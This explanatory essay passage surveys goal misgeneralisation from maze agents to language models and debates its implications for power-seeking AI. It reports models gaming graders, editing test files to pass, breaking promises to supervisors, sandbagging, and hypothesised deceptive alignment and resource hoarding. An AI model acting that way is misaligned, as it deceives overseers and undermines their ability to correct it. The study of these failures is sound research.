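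ACE's agent may also have done better partly because it trained in the new levels and the ordinary agent did not. That practice may have made it better at dealing with monsters when the coin is in an awkward place. Training another agent in the same levels with the other candidate reward, for reaching the right-hand end, would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the reward, but none of the four agents compared was trained this way. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outside researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment.

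ACE needs images, but not rewards, from the changed levels before the agent is deployed there, so the designer must have some access to the deployment environment. One of the candidates must also match the intended goal. One human choice is enough to decide between two possible goals, but a complex environment may contain many features that correlated with reward during training, and a person may not be able to tell from an image which candidate is right.

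In the keys game, unlike the coin game, the training data already show which event earns the reward, so an algorithm that learns reward functions from them should find the correct one without human help. But the agent's policy has still learned to go out of its way for every key. Finding the correct reward function would not change that unless the agent then used it to practise in levels with surplus keys.

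A designer who cannot train in levels that separate the features could also use Brown and Young's method, which calculates an agent's preferences from its training history, to compare training plans before running them and choose the one with the best predicted behaviour. But fitting the method requires agents' choices in environments that separate the features, so the designer would still need such environments for testing, even if the final agent never trained in them.

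## Looking for the same failure in language models

In a maze, a designer can list every object that an agent might pursue. This is much harder with a language model, whose inputs and actions are text. The feature correlated with reward may be a word, a layout such as a bulleted list, or the position of an answer among several options. The model has also learned from ordinary text before reinforcement learning starts. It may already associate certain words with certain tools, and it may have learned that an automated *grader* scores its answers, which makes the grader's approval another goal it could learn to pursue.

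As with the maze agents, researchers need tests in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. These tests are easiest to find when the researchers built the proxy into training themselves.

### Maths questions whose answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. They trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the four options shuffled.

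Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. These figures alone are weak evidence of whether it could still do the maths. Suppose it chose A regardless of the question 92% of the time and otherwise answered as well as before. It would score about 30%. If it had lost all its ability and guessed, it would score 25%. With only 135 questions, we can't reliably distinguish these scores.

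The written reasoning is more informative. In one problem, a Qwen2.5-3B model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues found such cases in 19% of this model's answers with a simple check of the last number in the reasoning, and in 66% with a language model as judge. A model that always chose A would get about 75% of the shuffled questions wrong, so the judge's figure suggests that the reasoning behind most of the mistakes was sound. For Llama 3.1-8B, the judge's figure was only 29%. It should have been nearer 57% if the model's ability had been intact, so its reasoning probably got worse too.

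Choosing A earns no reward when A is wrong, so comparing returns rules out specification gaming. When the model's reasoning remains sound, the failure is goal misgeneralisation. It is a less striking case than the keys agent, because choosing A requires no arithmetic, while the keys agent uses its navigation skill to reach more keys.

The order of training may have encouraged the split between reasoning and answer, because in two of the three stages the models had to choose an option before writing any reasoning. They first learned to give only a letter, then to give the answer before the reasoning, and finally to reason first.

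Size did not reliably predict which models would fail. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, although it is larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

The tendency to choose option A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between a career killing people and a career in honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Swapping the options shows that the model chose by position and had not learned to favor violent answers.

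Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models but not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early goals. A developer who checked only the maths score could therefore declare a model repaired too soon. However, the experiment used one extreme correlation, and a developer would probably notice that every answer was A.

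### A label that triggers a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a subtler proxy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python code. In each run, they attached a cue, such as a line naming a web index as the source, to all the factual questions. They then attached the same cue to maths problems, where a search doesn't help.

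With the web-index line, the model searched on 40.1% of the problems in a set of school maths questions, compared with 0.9% without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the extra searches. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a useless search did not reduce it if the model still answered correctly. Similarly, a detour for a surplus key barely reduces the keys agent's return at a discount factor of 0.999.

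Yang and colleagues also attached cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems in training, but these cues had no comparable effect. They attribute the difference to how well the model learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but its accuracy on maths stayed at 45–50%. If using Python seldom improved the result, GRPO would have done little to reinforce its use, with or without a cue.

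They then swapped the cues. Attaching programming cues to the factual questions raised useless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though the model learned that task well. A cue therefore seems to work best when the model already associates it with the tool. Unlike an agent that starts training with random weights, a language model has such associations from earlier training, so a designer who wants to predict its proxies has to consider that training as well as the rewards.

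Yang and colleagues also varied how often the cue appeared with factual questions and with maths questions. In these runs, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between markers.

| Share of cues on factual questions | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
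| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The language model could have needed more counterexamples because a needless search may not reduce its reward, whereas a CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward. But each row comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

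To fix this, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Useless searches on maths problems fell to almost zero, and accuracy held up. They report results only for maths problems, so the model may have stopped searching on factual questions too.

### Reward models that favour length and lists

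In both experiments the reward for a correct answer was sound. Developers often lack such a reward for open-ended requests, so they use a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It gives each answer R to a question Q a score r(Q, R), and the predicted probability that people prefer the first of two answers is

P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(Q, R₁) − r(Q, R₂)))

A reward model can itself learn a spurious correlation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that detected only lists would match this rate by scoring answers with lists 0.64 higher. A language model trained on those scores could then get the higher score by putting a list in every answer, even where a list makes no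 sense.

To find out what reward models had learned, Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

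The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences but −0.12 with people's. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. A strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model is wrong.

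Retraining with examples that marked the exaggerated answers as worse reduced the average disagreement only to 32.5%. Correcting for one feature can also shift the problem to others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a language model trained against a reward model corrected for length bias may exploit related features instead, especially flattery and a confident tone. It also cites evidence that two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

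A reward model's accuracy may not reveal these problems. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write a justification before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, another language model judged between 37% and 62% of the justifications from one such model, RRM-32B, to be unsound even though its verdict was right. Benchmarks can also contain misleading correlations. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark RewardBench2 and found that length and formatting often distinguished the better answers from the worse ones, but it did not test whether any particular reward model uses these features.

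A language model that learns from such a reward model to write too many lists is as hard to classify as InstructGPT, and for the same reason.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit caused partly by a faulty reward and partly by generalisation. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without the personality.

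Some of that difference was to be expected, because the instructions for the personality called for playful language. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that this reward tended to score those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Within the Nerdy condition, the main fault was in the reward, which favored the unwanted metaphors over plainer answers.

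OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, so it cannot directly explain mentions of goblins in other responses. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, though not necessarily by the same number. If mentions rose tenfold in both conditions, for example, they might go from 100 to 1,000 per million responses with the prompt and from 2 to 20 without it. The rise without the prompt is OpenAI's best evidence that the habit generalised beyond the condition where it earned reward.

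A later stage of training probably spread the habit further. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as examples for other models to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on such examples learns to mention the creatures because the examples do, so this part of the spread can be explained without misgeneralisation. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

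OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

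The account gives no results from a model retrained with only the reward removed, or with only the examples filtered, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed. The goblin habit also barely counts as a goal, because the models did not steer conversations skilfully towards goblins as the keys agent steers towards keys. The case is better evidence that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded than that a language model has acquired a new goal.

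### Pursuing the task or the grader's approval

More seriously, a model might learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. Suppose a coding model is trying either to write the program the user wants or to write whatever its grader will score highly. Both aims produce the same program when the grader rewards good programs, but the second earns more reward when the grader makes a mistake.

Adding training levels that distinguish this proxy from the task therefore cannot remove it, because a model that correctly predicts its grader never gets less reward than one that pursues the task. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* similarly notes that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to achieve high reward.

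Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, developed a way to measure *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker in this sense, as the boat in CoastRunners did, because it may have no representation of a grader.

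Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect reward-seeking. In tests designed to provoke it, two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training) reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also an unreliable test. One checkpoint, asked for an odd number, chose an even one because stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. But other models recognised such prompts as tests and did what the user asked because they expected that to score well.

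### Training on opposite claims about the grader

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two coding styles that exclude each other, such as building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents describing a world where the grader rewards comprehensions, and about as many where users prefer loops.
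3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each writes comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D does not − rate of f when D prefers f and G does not

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that has only a general preference for comprehensions would write them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before averaging over several styles, so that styles with very high or low rates still count. On this scale, a rise from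 90% to 93% is about as large as one from 50% to 60%.

The documents need the second party because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others agreed. A model told that the grader rewards comprehensions might write them because it assumes that users want them too. The documents also avoid describing how AI models behave, because Højmark and colleagues wanted to rule out imitation. In an earlier experiment, the AI company Anthropic trained models on documents describing a Claude that often exploits its rewards or one that never does, which tests whether a model takes on the described character.

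To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, each to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

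### Results for o3 and gpt-oss-120b

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

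They then tested honesty. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other claimed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
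|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken promises at about the same rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The claim that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before with both sets of documents, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

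Another comparison used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests, which the models had learned to pass by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights. Each figure is the difference between two copies' rates, not the percentage of the time that the model obeyed the grader. The figures come from one coding style (comprehensions or loops) on the short Python tasks, though the other two styles showed the same trend.

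The documents never mentioned the exploits that Redwood's models had learned, so the larger gap suggests something broader than a habit of editing test files. It is unclear how much broader, since quotation marks and loops in short programs are a narrow sample of a model's behavior.

### Objections to the belief test

The documents' claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops is less believable than the claim that a grader rewards a coding style, and this could inflate the gap. Højmark and colleagues reply that a difference in believability cannot explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents. Changes were also small for pairs without the grader, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply retain documents better. This result does not rule out that reinforcement learning made documents about graders, in particular, easier to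 absorb.

Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it "unlearn" skills if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that this had already happened and underperformed because it thought it was no longer clever enough. Models also often failed to recall the planted facts during harder tasks, although they could state them when asked. A gap of zero might therefore mean either that a model ignores its grader or that it did not recall the documents' claims during the task.

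The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The promise-breaking rates come from a model without safety training, so they do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

Even a reliable gap leaves some uncertainty about the motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. A model might also value approval for its own sake, or seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The test's developers think current models mostly value approval for its own sake, but their results fit both explanations. To distinguish the two, they suggest changing a different belief, about whether graders have any power over what the model can achieve later. A model that seeks approval only as a means should lose interest in graders without that power, while one that values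 approval for its own sake should not.

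## Judging what the example implies for more capable systems

An agent that collects useless keys in a small maze is harmless, but Ngo and colleagues cite it to support a much larger claim, that AI systems able to match people at most intellectual work could learn unintended goals and seek power in pursuing them. Their critics mostly accept the maze results but dispute how much we can learn from them about systems that start with a broad knowledge of the world.

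### The argument step by step

Ngo and colleagues assume that a developer first trains a large network to predict text and other data (pretraining), then applies reinforcement learning with rewards based on human judgements. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As policies become more capable, they will increasingly plan, choosing actions by predicting whether these lead to outcomes they favour. Those outcomes are the policy's goals.
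2. Some goals will apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. InstructGPT, for example, learned to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French.
3. All else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal that correlates more consistently with reward.
4. Some unwanted goals correlate consistently with reward.
5. Most far-reaching goals give a policy reason to seek power, since money, influence and avoiding shutdown help with almost any of them.

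They describe three routes to the fourth step. Rewards may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. For example, if human supervisors often reward answers that match their own false beliefs, a policy may learn to be convincing because that gets more reward than telling the truth. A policy may also fixate on the feedback mechanism, for instance by trying to raise the number its supervisor records. This could happen even with a perfect reward function, because tampering with the record can produce high reward under any function.

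The keys agent illustrates the remaining route, spurious correlations. Training on a wider range of tasks should remove many of them, because few features correlate with reward in every task. But Ngo and colleagues expect some to survive, such as the correlation between reward and acquiring resources. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them.

The third step cannot explain the keys result on its own. In the keys game, opening boxes correlates more closely with reward than collecting keys does, so the rule favours the intended goal. The agent would learn to pursue keys only if something else favoured that goal, such as its simplicity or the early signal that a key gives. Ngo and colleagues allow for imperfect correlations, and suggest that a policy might learn an unwanted goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it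 isn't rewarded.

### How a resource differs from a key

An extra key is worthless once the agent has one for every box. Money and computing time rarely become worthless, so their link with success is more stable than the link between keys and reward. But beyond a certain point, acquiring more resources may no longer be what the designer wants, because the agent may be taking them from other people or making itself harder to stop. If the reward function ignores those harms, the failure is at least partly due to how the reward was specified.

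Hoarding is also harder to interpret in more capable systems. Surplus keys are useful only to an agent that values keys, but more money is useful for almost any long-term goal. Ngo and colleagues say this is to be expected, because whatever helps with many training tasks will probably help after deployment too. To find out whether an agent values a resource for its own sake, a tester therefore needs a case where more of it is clearly useless, such as credits that expire when the task ends.

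Ngo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which larger language models with more training on human feedback produced text expressing a greater desire to acquire resources. They also cite a 2023 study of text-based games, where models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Stated desires are weak evidence of how a model will act, and a game may directly reward gaining power. Neither study shows an agent gathering resources after they have stopped being useful.

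Capable systems may also behave well in training for reasons that no maze agent could have. Whatever its goal, a policy that understands its own training has reason to earn high reward, because people will then be more likely to trust and deploy it, and training will be less likely to change its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It would make an arbitrary long-term goal correlate with reward, and training on more varied tasks would not necessarily break the correlation.

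### Better predictions in pursuit of the wrong goal

Some agents plan with two separate learned models, one that predicts the results of actions and one that estimates their reward. PlaNet, a 2018 system that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, uses these models to evaluate many possible sequences of actions and refine its plan. If the reward model is wrong, more accurate predictions can make the outcome worse.

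The earlier level with 4 keys, 2 boxes and time for four moves shows the effect. Suppose an agent's predictions are sometimes wrong, so it arrives at a box when it meant to reach a key, or the reverse. A box opens only if the agent is carrying a key. The table gives the average number of boxes each agent opens.

| Share of moves that end at the wrong kind of object | Alternating agent | Keys-first agent |
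|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 1.37 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.73 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 |

When half the moves go wrong, the two agents open the same number of boxes despite their different goals. As their predictions improve, the alternating agent opens more boxes and the keys-first agent opens fewer, because it reaches fewer by mistake. In the training level with 2 keys and 4 boxes, however, both agents open two boxes if their predictions are perfect. Training would therefore encourage better predictions, which later cause the keys-first agent to open no boxes.

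Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that more powerful planning leads to such orderly pursuit of a goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible surgical plans, estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system searches through enough plans, they expect it to exploit errors in the estimate, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

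Ngo and colleagues consider a system that predicts more accurately, while Belrose and Pope consider one that searches longer with an unreliable way of scoring plans. A system can fail without seeking power, as a hospital that never operates would. The keys agent partly fits both arguments, since it efficiently collects real keys but also chases the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

### What the comparison with evolution adds

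The original proposal for the keys game compared the agent with people who crave calories even when food is plentiful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Natural selection could more easily make sugar taste good to them than give them a concept of healthy food and a desire for it. People later came to understand nutrition but still like sugar.

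The order of events is the most useful part of the analogy. A proxy learned early can persist after the learner becomes able to understand the intended goal, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing the features of earlier goals.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that ancient and modern humans are different "training runs". People learn throughout their lives, and a person born today learns in today's surroundings. In the keys game, this would be like training one agent where keys are scarce and a new one where they are plentiful. The actual test takes an agent trained where keys are scarce and puts it where keys are plentiful, with no further training.

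Modern people inherit a tendency to find sugar rewarding. A child who learns to seek out sweets is pursuing something the brain's reward system does reward, whereas the keys agent's reward function gives no reward for collecting keys. Within one lifetime, the taste for sugar therefore looks more like a faulty reward function than like goal misgeneralisation.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also point out that natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. The genome holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. They think human learning is a closer parallel to gradient descent, and it often produces the values that a culture teaches. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

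*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training AI to breeding dogs, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they favour. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay notes that this does not prove safety, because superintelligent dogs might decide to replace humans with more devoted owners.

Pope concludes that if the mechanism behind an event in human evolution does not apply to AI, forecasts of AI development should not cite evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparison.

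The coin and keys agents, which are networks trained by gradient descent, show directly that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another. That modest claim doesn't need support from evolution. Evolution is also limited evidence about how often this will happen in large systems, or how severe it will be, because it is a single case with a quite different mechanism.

### What pretraining changes

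The keys agent started with random weights and had no concept of a task or an instruction, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with concepts learned from a vast amount of human writing. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* contrasts this with the genome, which contains no concept of reproductive fitness. A language model can explain what its developers want, and later training can connect that understanding to its behaviour. For example, a model can recognise that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently say so.

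Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks models inherit many humanlike motivations or "personas" from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among them instead of giving the model an entirely new goal. If so, the keys agent is a poor guide to language models, because nearly any humanlike character with a box to open would understand that one key is enough.

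Ngo and colleagues argue that understanding the intended goal does not make a model adopt it. The training algorithm favours whatever earns reward and suits the network's inductive biases, and the model does not choose its own goals. The essay on selective breeding concedes that a concept may not influence a model's motives. Pretraining can also supply a proxy. In the web-search experiment, a misleading cue worked best when the model already associated it with searching.

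The same issue arises for the concept of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that algorithms such as PPO strengthen whatever computations led to a reward, and that these are usually about the task. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at spotting and moving rubbish. If it later discovers that a button delivers its reward, it still hasn't been trained to aim for the button.

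Turner's argument weakens the case that agents will fixate on the feedback mechanism, but it supports the concern about spurious correlations. Turner writes that if the goal is always the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also expects an agent to start pursuing something that has accompanied reward before it could come to pursue reward itself.

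In a later reassessment, Turner withdraws part of the argument. The original essay assumed that an agent would form its goals before it knew what reward was, but language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider the direct pursuit of reward more likely, but still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The belief tests on o3 are evidence against Turner's expectation, although several motives besides valuing reward for its own sake could explain the results.

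### Can developers train the correlation away?

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels was enough to prevent most of the failure. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay finds it significant that the agents then learned to seek the coin, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new levels. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar process on a larger scale. They argue that OpenAI made its models much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

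The researchers who moved the coin knew that its position mattered. To prevent a system from hoarding resources, a developer would need training tasks where gathering more earns less reward than stopping, and would need them for many kinds of resource. Regret-based training could find such tasks only if the task generator produces them and the reward function penalizes the harm. Ngo and colleagues add that punishing visible power-seeking may teach a policy to seek power discreetly.

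Yudkowsky and Soares also object that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to resist correction, but the methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat them. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long range between these two levels of power. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems of intermediate power should give developers time to notice problems and correct them. This reply works best if the failures of intermediate systems are visible and resemble those of stronger systems. A system that behaves well only because it expects to be corrected would meet neither condition.

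### Arguments from the number of possible goals

In another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reason to expect unwanted goals. Many motives lead to good performance in training, so an AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to value smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. The researcher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument about *schemers*, systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. Because very many goals could motivate scheming, training seems likely to produce a schemer, other things equal.

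Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take the example of a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If training covers 992 pairs, the number of functions that fit all of them is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

and nearly all of these functions give wrong answers for most other pairs. Real networks nevertheless learn to add new pairs. Researchers have also deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, so bad solutions exist and ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

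Several commenters defend a version of the argument that weights each function by the number of parameter settings that produce it. Simple functions have many more such settings than complicated ones, so this version correctly predicts that networks generalise. It does not follow that the simplest goal is the intended one. Steven Byrnes adds that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so the training data would not rule out any goal. But he also says that this kind of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, so the coin and keys experiments cannot test it.

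*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position, treating counting as a reason for uncertainty and as weak evidence at most. It compares choosing a random goal to drawing a random chord in a circle with an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. A "random" chord or goal therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method for picking it. One commenter objected that goals compatible with human welfare would be rare under almost any reasonable method.

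These objections apply less to Ngo and colleagues' example of resources, because they name a particular goal and explain why training might reinforce it. The keys experiment also began with a specific prediction, based on the rules of the game. Doubts about counting are a stronger objection to the claim that AI systems will have goals nobody could foresee.

### Observations that would favour each side

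Good behaviour in everyday use does not settle the dispute, because the critics expect it and a scheming model would show it too. Barnett and colleagues complain that a theory compatible with every observation cannot be tested. Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting the keys game to pretrained agents and a realistic resource, and deliberately making that resource a proxy for reward during training.

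| Experiment | Result that would strengthen the concern | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents on tasks where money is always short, then test them with more than they can use | They go on acquiring money at the task's expense, although they can explain what the user wants | They stop when they have enough |
| Add a few training tasks with surplus money, then test with surplus computing time | They stop hoarding money but hoard computing time | They hoard neither |
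| Repeat the training with larger models | The larger models hoard more | The larger models hoard less |
| Convince the agents that nobody will check or correct them | They hoard more than before | Their behaviour stays the same |

The second experiment matters most for the claim that varied training is enough, because it tests whether agents learn a general lesson or a narrow exception.

Turner has published a testable prediction about whether AI systems directly pursue reward. The prediction fails if a published result shows a system that, after standard reinforcement learning with no instruction to maximise reward, reliably chooses more reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The system must do this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and it must also try to influence the reward signal itself. If the behaviour also appears in a model trained on no text about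 AI, it probably came from reinforcement learning and not from imitating stories about misbehaving machines.

Either result would be evidence about whether agents fixate on the feedback mechanism, but it would not settle whether they learn spurious proxies, because an agent that hoards resources may pursue its reward signal no more than the keys agent does.
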